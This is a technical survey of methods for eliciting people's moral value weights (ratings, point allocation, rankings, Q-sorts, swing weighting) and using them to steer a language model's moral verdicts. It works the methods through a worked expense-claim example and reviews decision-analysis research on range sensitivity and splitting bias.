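# Eliciting moral value weights from people and communities to steer a language model's moral verdicts

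## How value weights change a model's moral verdict

Value weight elicitation means finding out how much each moral value counts for a person or community and recording the answer in a form that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can use when it judges a moral case. A value is a consideration, such as honesty or loyalty, that can count for or against an action. A value weight is a number for how much one value counts relative to the others, and a weight profile is the full set of weights for one person or community. Most of the methods come from psychology, survey research and decision analysis, fields that measured people's priorities long before the results were used in machines.

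Weights matter because two colleagues can accept the same facts and name the same values, yet reach opposite verdicts if one puts loyalty first and the other honesty. Developers usually train language models on pooled human feedback, which pulls a model toward one average set of priorities that can't match both colleagues'. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call one alternative steerable pluralism, in which users can steer a model so that its responses faithfully reflect a chosen value, framework or population. A weight profile is one way to steer such a model.

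### The weighted sum

The simplest system that uses weights works like this. The model reads a case and lists the values at stake. For each value it gives a relevance score r between 0 and 1, for how far the value is at stake, and a valence v, which is +1 if the value speaks for the action and −1 if it speaks against. The profile supplies the weight w. Multiply the three numbers for each value and add up the results:

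S = Σ (w × r × v)

The action is acceptable if S is positive and unacceptable if S is negative. Relevance and valence come from the model and describe the case, so only the weights describe the person. The weights usually sum to 1 for convenience, but doubling all of them would double S without changing its sign.

Suppose a model must judge whether an employee should report a friend at work who has padded some expense claims. The model finds four values at stake: honesty and fairness, which favor reporting, and loyalty and care, which count against it.

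| Value | Relevance | Valence | Contribution with all weights at 0.25 | Contribution with loyalty at 0.4, the rest at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | +1 | +0.225 | +0.18 |
| Fairness | 0.6 | +1 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Loyalty | 0.8 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Care | 0.5 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.10 |
| **S** | | | **+0.05** | **−0.12** |

The verdict is to report the friend when all values have equal weight. It changes to not reporting the friend for someone who gives loyalty twice the weight of any other value, even though the model's interpretation of the case is the same.

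If loyalty has weight L and the other three values share the rest equally, each of those three has weight (1 − L)/3. Together they contribute (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5) × (1 − L)/3 = (1 − L)/3, and loyalty subtracts 0.8 × L. The two amounts are equal when L is 5/17, or about 0.294, and the verdict flips above that. Equal weighting puts loyalty at 0.25, so increasing its weight by less than 0.05 is enough to reverse the verdict.

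The model's own scores affect the verdict as much as the weights do. If it had scored honesty's relevance at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the threshold for loyalty would have dropped to about 0.273. With equal weights, any honesty score below 0.7 would reverse the verdict even though the person's priorities hadn't changed. When every value the model lists points the same way, no set of positive weights can change the sign of S. The sum also can't represent a veto. Someone who would never inform on a friend can only approximate that rule by giving loyalty nearly all the weight, and then honesty and fairness hardly count in any other case that involves loyalty.

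### Value Kaleidoscope

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced this style of scoring, along with the ValuePrism dataset and Kaleido, a model trained on that dataset. To build the dataset, they started with 1.3 million situations that the public had typed into the demo of Delphi, an earlier moral judgment model, and filtered them down to 31,000. They then asked GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties bearing on each situation and to label each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or possibly either. This produced about 218,000 entries: roughly 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties. Rights and duties enter the sum in the same way as values.

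Kaleido generates values, rights and duties for a situation, gives probabilities for the relevance and valence of each, and writes a sentence of explanation. In the sample output in the code repository for *Value Kaleidoscope*, the action is biking to work instead of driving. Convenience gets a relevance of 0.98 and a valence split of 0.75 opposes, 0.22 either and 0.03 supports, so rounding its valence to −1 loses little. Kaleido rates the right to choose one's mode of transportation fully relevant but puts 0.74 of the valence on "either". A system that allows only +1 and −1 has to treat that right as either supporting or opposing the action.

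The original paper summed relevance times valence without weights, so every consideration counted equally once the model had set its relevance. The paper did note that users could assign a weight of zero to any value they wanted to exclude. A weight profile also allows any weight between zero and one.

The scores are good on valence. Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of ValuePrism. They unanimously rated 91% of the entries good and unanimously accepted 87% of the valence labels. Raters agreed with 92.6% of the valences from the largest version of Kaleido, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's, and preferred Kaleido's lists of values to GPT-4's 58% of the time.

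Kaleido's relevance scores agree only weakly with people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues had 18 people say whether each of 700 values, rights and duties was relevant to its situation, and compared the share who said yes with Kaleido's score. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on the size of the model, and the largest model did worst. Much of this is explained by the training, which included no human judgments of relevance. The positive examples were values GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the negative examples were values borrowed from other situations, so the score is closer to an estimate of whether GPT-4 would have listed the value. This makes it an unreliable number to multiply a carefully elicited weight by. A current model could do the scoring instead of Kaleido, which builds on Flan-T5 from 2022, but its relevance scores would need the same check against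 people.

The lists may also reflect some groups' values more than others'. The team recruited 613 annotators from varied backgrounds and asked whether they agreed with the listed values and whether any perspective was missing. It found no significant differences between demographic groups. All the annotators lived in the United States, so the result is weak evidence about people in other countries.

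Even without weights, the sum matches some collections of moral judgments fairly well and others poorly. It matched 77.9% of the labels in ETHICS, a benchmark of crowdsourced moral judgments, where always giving the most common answer scores 51.6%. On Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms, it scored 48.2% against a baseline of 46.7%, rising to 63.0% after a simple recalibration. When the values conflicted, the output was more evenly spread between support and opposition, and other researchers were more likely to have marked the case as ambiguous or controversial. These are the cases in which weights can decide the verdict. The team also wrote ten plainly bad actions and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido produced no supporting value for any of the bad ones and no opposing value for any of the good ones. Twenty cases is a small test, but it suggests that reweighting would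 not easily make the verdict on a plainly bad action favorable.

Later work has mostly used the ValuePrism dataset and the Kaleido model separately. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) turns ValuePrism into training data for a model that gives several perspectives in one answer. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) keeps ValuePrism's "oppose", "either" and "support" labels and adds ten classes of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) used the dataset as one of four benchmarks for comparing moral prompts on 12 open models. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran Kaleido on the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on real dilemmas, and condensed 3,783 different value expressions into 60 values. They later put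 these values into prompts as a numeric profile.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) is more directly about the formula. It treats Kaleido's relevance scores as voting power and the degrees of support as outcomes, and compares several ways of combining them. The utilitarian option is to add them up. A contractualist rule, which is meant to find a compromise each party could accept, may give a different result.

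### Arithmetic, numbers in the prompt, or a description

A profile can affect the verdict in three ways. In the expense case, a program could collect the model's relevance and valence scores and multiply them by the profile's weights, without including the profile in the prompt. Alternatively, the prompt could include the weights (loyalty 0.4, honesty 0.2 and so on) for the model to use in its judgment. The prompt could instead contain a text value profile, which describes the person's values in ordinary sentences without numbers, such as "This person puts loyalty to friends above most things but dislikes dishonesty."

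When a formula outside the model chooses the answer, the model's scores can be reused. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model score possible answers to a question on six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority, and then used a formula to choose the answer for a given moral profile. They scored the answers once and could then test all 117,649 possible profiles. When they instead described the profile in the prompt, they had to run the model again for each new profile, so they tested a sample of 60.

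Without the formula, the model tended to choose answers that scored high on every foundation, and describing a different profile in the prompt did not fully correct this. With the formula, accuracy was about the same for high and low targets. The overall gains were modest, though. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula chose the right answer 58.9% of the time and the description 54.8%, neither far above guessing. The gap was wider on a second set of questions, about qualities of style and helpfulness, at 68.4% against 57.2%. Unlike the weighted sum, the formula picks the answer whose scores lie closest to a target, so it represents how much care an answer should contain rather than how much care should count relative to loyalty. Adams and colleagues leave weighting by importance to future work.

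In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison between applying value weights by formula and putting them in a model's prompt. They asked 40 people to rate six values from 0 to 1 and then rank possible actions in 11 household scenarios. Their system uses a small trained network to score each action on each value, then combines the scores with the person's ratings by formula. Its rankings were 73.2% similar to people's own, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5, which got the same ratings in its prompt along with definitions and two worked examples. The formula also picked people's first choice more often, 46% of the time against 38%. Removing the personal weights from the system's final step cut the similarity to 61.1%.

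There are good reasons to be cautious about the four-point gap. The network had trained on nearly 12,000 scenarios of the same general kind, so the comparison mixes the effect of the formula with the effect of the training. Participants were also told to follow the ratings they had just given when ranking the actions, which builds in some of the agreement. Finally, deciding what to do around the house differs from judging whether an act is wrong.

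Descriptions work better when they are short and limited to relevant values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took 152 real questionnaire profiles covering 19 values and asked a model for advice on dilemmas. One version of the prompt described the whole profile. Another multiplied the person's score for each value by the model's relevance score, the same w × r as in the weighted sum, and named only the two highest-scoring values, plus up to two relevant ones that the person ranked low. They measured how well the order of values in the advice matched the person's own order. The rank correlation was 0.131 with no profile, 0.292 with the full description and 0.372 with the selected values. Another language model rated the advice for this comparison. Human readers saw a smaller effect, with the targeted values rising by 0.19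 points on a six-point scale. Still, it is sensible to choose the values by arithmetic and leave the advice to the model. *VISPA* (2026) offers similar evidence, since choosing values by relevance worked better than choosing the same number at random.

Descriptions can also carry a lot of information. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model wrote text profiles from examples of a person's ratings. The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in those examples and carried more information than demographics did. Unlike a single weight, a sentence can state a condition, such as loyalty to friends unless it hurts someone else. But descriptions are less precise, since "cares a great deal about loyalty" could mean a weight above or below 0.294. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) partly fixes this with four graded phrases, from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects",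 but four steps are still coarse. Numbers in the prompt are more exact only if the model treats 0.4 as twice 0.2.

Some researchers change the model's internals instead of its prompt. *Where Paths Split* (2026) takes two numbers that sum to one, for utilitarian reasoning (judging by consequences) and deontological reasoning (judging by duties), and adjusts the model's internal states to match them as the model writes. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026), a model first predicts how many people would benefit and how strong a commitment is, and the researchers edit the stored weights that combine those predictions into a decision. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists at least six new methods from 2026 alone, but a faster or subtler way of applying a profile doesn't make the profile itself right.

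### Where the weights come from

Researchers can get value weights through four kinds of method. In direct rating, people score or rank values by how important each is to them, or divide points among them, which gives stated weights. In trade-off questions, people choose between two values or between two cases that set the values against each other. Inference estimates the weights that would best explain judgments a person has already made. Weights that come from choices or judgments about cases are called revealed weights. The fourth kind converts answers to existing questionnaires into weights, using sources such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for things like care, loyalty and authority, or the World Values Survey, which covers many countries.

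Three tests apply to all of them. Reliability is whether the same person gives the same weights when asked again. Burden is how much time and effort the questions take. Sensitivity to framing is whether the weights change when the wording, order or scale changes but the meaning does not. In the expense case, a one-point change in one rating can reverse the verdict. Suppose someone rates honesty, fairness and care at 6 out of 10 and loyalty at 7. Loyalty's weight is then 7/25, or 0.28, and the verdict is to report the friend. If the same person rates loyalty at 8 next week, its weight is 8/26, or about 0.31, and the verdict is not to report the friend.

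## Choosing the values and defining what a weight measures

When someone rates loyalty at 8 out of 10, the 8 can express either how important loyalty is to them in general or a rate of exchange between specified amounts of two values, such as how serious a lie they would accept to avoid a particular betrayal. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as a rate of exchange: how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. A weighted sum needs rates of exchange, but people who rate values tend to give general importance.

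### Importance and exchange rates

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. That person still wouldn't take an otherwise worse job that paid 10 Finnish marks more, because such a small difference matters little to them even though salary in general matters a great deal.

Multi-attribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, deals with this by tying each weight to a range of levels on its attribute. The total is again a weighted sum, in which an option's score on each attribute runs from 0 for the worst level in the range to 1 for the best. Going from worst to best on one attribute therefore adds that attribute's weight to the total. For the totals to rank options as the person would, each weight has to measure how much the person values that whole improvement relative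 to going from worst to best on the other attributes.

For moral values, the relevance scale is the range. In the expense case, a weight of 0.4 for loyalty and 0.2 for honesty means that 0.1 of relevance on loyalty cancels 0.2 on honesty. Suppose a relevance of 1 for loyalty stands for a betrayal that sends a friend to prison, and some case scores 0.4. If a developer redefines 1 as a betrayal that gets a friend fired, which the person considers half as bad, the same case scores 0.8, and loyalty's weight has to halve relative to the others to keep the same balance. The person would give the same answer to "how much does loyalty matter to you?" before and after the change, so that answer can't be the weight.

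Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, uses three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100 to show how badly weights can mislead when they ignore the range of the options. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the worst of the three cars on each attribute scores 0 and the best scores 10, the cheapest car wins easily, even though it is worst or tied for worst on everything else. The buyer was weighting price in general, but the scoring applies that weight to a difference of $200. Adjusting the weights to the ranges would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win.

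People don't make this adjustment well by themselves. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. On an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, Monat gives their average as 0.34. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking for weights. By Monat's account, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index, swing weighting (in which people compare improvements from worst to best) scored 0.62, and trade-off questions scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer proposed that weights follow the ranges more closely when the task makes people compare amounts of different attributes.

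One defense of importance ratings is that people already have a sensible range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found that weights barely changed when the range did, and suggested this explanation. But von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on people's intuitive ranges and found them no better than the other weights.

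The same problem occurs in real decisions. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in cost. They also discuss "protected values", which people refuse to trade against anything else, especially money. These could make the problem worse for moral values than for cars. People who hold a protected value treat it as a veto and have no exchange rate to report, so they should be asked about the decision rule instead.

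Monat proposes keeping importance ratings but fixing the ends of each scale in advance, using the worst and best levels the person can reasonably imagine instead of the worst and best options on offer. A relevance score that runs from 0 to 1 in every case already has fixed ends, so the weights don't need adjusting between cases. The ends still need a description. The UK Government Analysis Function (2024), in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, advises analysts to describe at least the upper and lower limits of each criterion, because otherwise people may imagine different ranges. For loyalty, the upper limit might be "giving evidence that sends a close friend to prison". Without that description, one person may rate loyalty while thinking of prison and another while thinking of a missed birthday.

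### Counting the stakes twice

Relevance can mean that a value comes up in a case, or it can mean how much is at stake for that value. A white lie and perjury both involve honesty, so their scores would be similar in the first sense and far apart in the second. Kaleido's relevance score is closer to the first because of its training. A weighted sum of such scores leaves out how serious the lie is. A general weight for honesty can't correct this, because it multiplies the score by the same amount in both cases.

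If relevance does reflect seriousness, the developer may count seriousness twice. Suppose the model scores honesty's relevance at 0.45 when the friend has padded the claims by $50 and at 0.9 when the amount is $5,000. With a weight of 0.2, honesty's contribution doubles from 0.09 to 0.18. But if the developer asks for the weights while the person is looking at the $5,000 case, the person might double honesty's weight because so much money is involved. The contribution would then be 0.36, four times the original. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would change these figures but wouldn't remove the double counting.

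Monat makes a related objection, that analysts who use fixed scales and also ask people to weigh the improvement from worst to best appear to count the range twice. This goes too far, since a weight has to cover the whole range of its scale wherever the ends are. Double counting happens when people have one range in mind for the weights but the scores use another, as in the $5,000 case. The safest approach is to ask for weights with both values as seriously at stake as the scale allows, and to use the relevance score for the facts of each case.

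*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses one function for the weight a person puts on a value in general and another for the weight the person assigns to a particular proposition in light of that value. It compares the two weights instead of multiplying them. A proposition is acceptable only if its weight on every value is at least as high as the person's general weight for that value, so someone who cares a lot about taste turns down a mediocre coffee that an indifferent person would drink. Because the general weight is a minimum standard, a profile built for this system would give misleading results in a weighted sum.

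### Length, overlap and splitting

A list of values can come from theory, such as Schwartz's ten values or the moral foundations, or from a community's own words. Russo and colleagues drew their 60 values from reasons that people and models gave, so their list is closer to the second kind. A list from theory makes communities easier to compare but can leave out what a particular group cares about. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) note in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that critics have called value questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context.

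Lists that people write themselves have other problems. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues observe in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* that stakeholders describe their own field in great detail and like to add objectives that favor the option they already prefer. They also cite Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), who found that people deciding alone often have trouble recognizing their own objectives. A community list can therefore be too detailed in some areas and have gaps in others.

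The length of the list affects the weights directly, because they have to sum to 1. In the 61 environmental and energy decisions that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert reviewed, the highest weight averaged 0.4 when there were five objectives or fewer and 0.18 when there were more than 15. In the long lists, 71% of objectives had a weight of 0.05 or less. In three cases with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important one. The participants may have wanted that, but the length of the list could also have caused it.

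Describing some values in more detail than others is a bigger problem. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options. Researchers call this the splitting bias, and Weber and colleagues attributed it to the extra attention that detail attracts.

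In the expense case, ratings of 80 for loyalty and 40 for each of the other three values give the same weights as before, 0.4 for loyalty and 0.2 for each of the others, and the verdict not to report the friend. Suppose the list's author splits honesty into "telling the truth" and "not misleading people", the person rates each of them at 40, and the model gives each a relevance of 0.9.

| Value | Relevance × valence | Weight before | Contribution before | Weight after | Contribution after |
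|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (after: telling the truth) | +0.9 | 0.2 | +0.18 | 0.167 | +0.15 |
| Not misleading people | +0.9 | – | – | 0.167 | +0.15 |
| Fairness | +0.6 | 0.2 | +0.12 | 0.167 | +0.10 |
| Loyalty | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.32 | 0.333 | −0.27 |
| Care | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.167 | −0.08 |
| **S** | | | **−0.12** | | **+0.05** |

The verdict flips to reporting the friend, although the person's view of honesty hasn't changed. To keep the original verdict, they would have to rate the two honesty items at 33 or less each, and few people would think to do that. A model that generates a new list of values for each case can cause the same error after the weights are final. If it lists both "honesty" and "truthfulness" and the program gives each of them honesty's weight of 0.2, S is +0.06.

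Later experiments confirmed that splitting an attribute changes weights but complicated the explanation. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, pointed out that the early studies had averaged weights across large groups. Such averages tend toward equal weights and may not match any individual's. When Pöyhönen and others looked at individuals, splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, argue that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of their priorities. Someone who gives loyalty 80 and another value 40 may only mean that loyalty comes first. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, instead propose that people start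 from equal weights and adjust too little. On either account, adding a second honesty item would tend to increase honesty's total weight.

Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested instruction and training with residents and students in a real dispute over a lake and river system. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert report that the bias appeared there even when people were instructed to avoid it. Pöyhönen reports that knowing more about the method can reduce biases, but the groups in that experiment were small.

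A more mechanical fix is to weight honesty as a whole first and then divide its 0.2 between the two items, which returns S to −0.12. This method introduces its own bias when families of values differ in size. If one family has two values and another has five, and all seven matter equally, the second family needs 2.5 times the weight of the first. People rarely give it that much. In 71% of the 103 profiles that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert checked, values in the smallest family had a higher average weight than values in the largest.

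Overlap between values is harder to spot than an obvious split. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues suggest looking for objectives whose scores rise and fall together across the options, and drawing a diagram of which objectives are only means to others. For a moral profile, the same correlation could be calculated from the model's relevance and valence scores over a set of past cases. A high correlation is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that two values overlap. Honesty and fairness may always support the same verdict in cases about expense claims, yet conflict when a frank reference would keep a disadvantaged applicant from getting a job. Another drawback of merging two values is that people may give the merged item less weight than they gave the two separately.

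A weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between two values doesn't depend on the others. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house buyer who values extra space for parties, but only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for them. If the house is expensive, the space just means more cleaning. Loyalty to a friend can work the same way if it counts for a lot until the friend has hurt someone and for nothing afterward. No single weight for loyalty fits both situations, and changing the list of values may not help.

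### One profile or one for each domain

The case for a single profile is that people's value priorities tend to be stable over time, a view Liscio and colleagues cite from Schwartz. They argue that knowing why citizens chose a solar subsidy (sustainability, say, or economic efficiency) helps with similar decisions later. There is also some experimental support. Monat describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, and in five of them the weight people gave an attribute didn't depend on its range. The exception used artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Beattie and Baron concluded that people have "true" weights that don't depend on context, and speculated that the reason is partly moral. In William Goldstein's study of apartment choices, however, students did change their weights as the range of rents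 changed.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, argue that a person's value priorities depend on context. Their example is a person who normally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. They also argue that people find it easier to choose between concrete options than between abstract values. In their account, a value system must include the person's priorities, the available options, and how far each option promotes or demotes each value.

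The pandemic example is weaker than it looks, because fixed weights can produce the same reversal. Suppose freedom has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, and each weight is multiplied by how much that value is at stake in a travel ban. Freedom's stake is 0.6. In a normal year safety's stake might be 0.3, so freedom outweighs safety by 0.36 to 0.12. In a pandemic safety's stake might rise to 1, so safety outweighs freedom by 0.40 to 0.36. Raising safety's weight as well would count the pandemic twice.

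Context-specific weights are necessary only if the exchange rate between values changes while the stakes stay equal. This seems to happen when people change roles. Someone may put loyalty to a friend above honesty in private life but far below it on a hiring panel, even if the friend has just as much to lose. Splitting loyalty into "loyalty in private life" and "loyalty at work" would capture this, but it lengthens the list and risks the splitting bias. Separate profiles avoid both problems but take longer to elicit, since eight values in five domains need 40 weights. A reasonable compromise is to start with one general profile, repeat a few equal-stakes questions in each domain, and build a second profile only where the answers differ enough to change verdicts.

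People from different communities can give a value the same weight but need opposite valences for the same action. Lera-Leri and colleagues note, for example, that wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures favor white.

### Checks before using a list

Marttunen, Haag and colleagues list the textbook criteria for a set of objectives: it should be complete, concise, free of overlap, understandable, measurable and suitable for adding up. Most of these are quick to test with a few dozen past cases and some people from the community.

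- Ask people what matters in several of the cases before they see the list, and note anything it leaves out.
- For each pair of similar values, ask for a case in which they point in opposite directions. If nobody can think of one, merge them or give them one weight to share.
- Ask a few people to explain each value in their own words and say which actions would honor it. This should catch differences like the one over funeral clothes.
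- Write a short description of the lowest and highest stakes for each value, and give the same descriptions to the model and to the people who set the weights.
- Change only the amount at stake in a case, such as $50 to $5,000, and see whether the model's relevance score moves. If it doesn't, the system needs a separate score for seriousness.
- Ask how much loyalty would balance a given amount of honesty when nobody else gets hurt, and again when somebody does. If the answers are far apart, a weighted sum is the wrong formula for that pair.
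- Split one value in two and have a few people rate both versions of the list. If verdicts change, weight the values in families or shorten the list before asking anyone else.

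## Asking people to rate, rank or divide points among values

Asking people directly for their weights requires little or no statistical analysis, but different ways of asking can produce different weights for the same person. In a close case, the choice of method alone can reverse the verdict.

### Ratings and points

To rate values, a person scores each one for importance, usually from 0 to 100 or on a five-point scale. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights that sum to 1. Suppose someone rates loyalty at 90, honesty at 80, fairness at 70 and care at 60. The total is 300, so the weights are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. In the expense case these weights give S = +0.04, and the verdict is to report the friend.

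In point allocation, the person divides 100 points among the values, and each value's weight is its points divided by 100. Every extra point for loyalty has to come from another value, and which value it comes from can change the verdict. Someone who gives loyalty and honesty 30 points each and fairness and care 20 each gets S = +0.05. If they raise loyalty to 40 by taking ten points from honesty, S falls to −0.12 and the verdict flips. If they take the points from care instead, S is +0.02 and the verdict stays the same. People may not think very hard about where the ten points should come from.

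Rating is more reliable than dividing points. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, collected people's weights on two occasions and used each set to choose among simulated options. The two sets led to the same choice 88% of the time when people had rated the attributes, but 74% when they had divided points. People also preferred rating.

Fixing the top of the rating scale may help a little more. *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001) compared plain ratings with two versions that fix one end of the scale. When people first gave the most important attribute 100 and rated the rest against it, their two sets of weights picked the same option 91% of the time, compared with 87% for plain ratings. When they first gave the least important attribute 10 and worked upward, the two sets agreed only 75% of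 the time. One likely reason is that people find it hard to judge how many times more important something is than an item they barely care about. The options in both experiments were simulated, so these percentages don't predict how often a moral verdict would stay the same after a second interview.

*Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* notes that people rarely do anything like rating or dividing points in everyday life. Point allocation also involves arithmetic that gets hard when the list is long. In *Does technique matter*, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) asked students to weight 14 criteria for funding health treatments. They grouped the criteria for the point task because they thought dividing 100 points among all 14 would be too demanding.

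### Rankings and Q-sorts

An online ranking task can be a series of simple choices. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, describes a survey that showed people five values and asked for the most important, then asked the same question about the remaining four, and so on until one was left. Ranking n values this way takes n − 1 choices. The psychologist Milton Rokeach, who did much of the early work on measuring values, had people rank two lists of 18 values, which would take 34 choices with this method.

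Many surveys ask for only a partial ranking. The sociologist Melvin Kohn gave parents a list of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Parents named the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. This sorts the list into five levels containing 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1 qualities. But Munson and McIntyre (1979), cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, estimated that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

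A rank order doesn't include any sizes, so a formula has to supply them. The best known gives rank-order centroid weights:

w_k = (1/n) × Σ 1/i, summed from i = k to n

Here n is the number of values and k is a value's rank, with 1 for the most important. For four values in a known order, the most extreme weights that fit the order are all the weight on the first value, half each on the first two, a third each on the first three, or a quarter each on all four. Any other weights that fit the order are a mixture of these four sets, and the formula gives the centroid, which is the average of the four. The top value gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52. The bottom value has weight in only one of the four sets, so it gets 1/16, or 0.06.

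The person who rated loyalty at 90 and care at 60 ranks the values in the order loyalty, honesty, fairness, care. Their centroid weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, which give S = −0.12. The verdict is now not to report the friend, although the person hasn't changed their mind.

Other formulas give results in between. The rank sum formula assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the four values, from highest ranked to lowest, and divides each by the total. The equal ratio formula makes each weight a fixed fraction of the one above it, here 0.716. The sum reciprocal formula gives the value ranked k out of n a score of 1/k + (n + 1 − k)/n, then divides each score by the total.

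| Method | Loyalty | Honesty | Fairness | Care | S | Report the friend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | +0.04 | Yes |
| Rank sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.02 | Yes |
| Equal ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.01 | No |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.05 | No |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.12 | No |

The centroid formula became popular because it did well in tests. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* compared three rank-based formulas and found that centroid weights identified the best option most accurately. But *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) points out that the formula treats all weights that fit the order as equally likely. This gives the top value a very large share, which misrepresents people who consider the values nearly equal. The person in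 the example seems to be one of them, since their lowest rating is two-thirds of their highest.

Weights from real decisions fall less steeply from rank to rank than centroid weights do. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas for turning ranks into weights against a large sample of real weights. Sum reciprocal weights were the closest on average, and making each weight 0.716 times the one ranked above it did about as well. Sum reciprocal is therefore a better default than the centroid, although the real weights could have been biased.

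People can also show how far apart values are in importance. In a method that Simos proposed in 1990, they arrange cards, one per value, in order of importance and insert blank cards where the gap between two values is larger. Danielson notes that the analyst still has to set one more number separately before converting the cards into weights.

A Q-sort ranks statements instead of named values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. One of the statements was "Betraying a close friend's trust for personal gain is deeply wrong." Each end column held eight statements and the middle one held 28, so people couldn't call everything important. They also had to write a short reason for each of the 16 statements in the end columns.

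Zheng and colleagues used the sorts to compare people with language models and did not produce value weights. A developer could average the scores of the statements that express each value, but would have to decide what score counts as zero weight. The choice of statements also limits what a sort can measure. In this set, 42 of the 140 statements were mainly about concern for the welfare of all people and none were mainly about humility. Sorting 140 statements is a lot of work for a handful of weights, so a Q-sort makes more sense for exploring what a community cares about than for building one person's profile.

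### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the person imagines every value at its worst level and says which one they would first raise to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points, and they score the others against it, giving 50 to one that is half as important. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights. A moral version might describe four wrongs: sending a close friend to prison, lying under oath, letting a colleague take the blame for something they didn't do, and leaving an injured person without help. The person says which they would most want to prevent and scores the rest against it. Because the question describes what is at stake, the answers reflect the difference between the worst and best levels better than plain importance ratings do.

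Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle* is the most favorable appraisal, and in it swing weighting performed best of the elicitation methods considered. Studies that asked patients to do swing weighting have been less encouraging.

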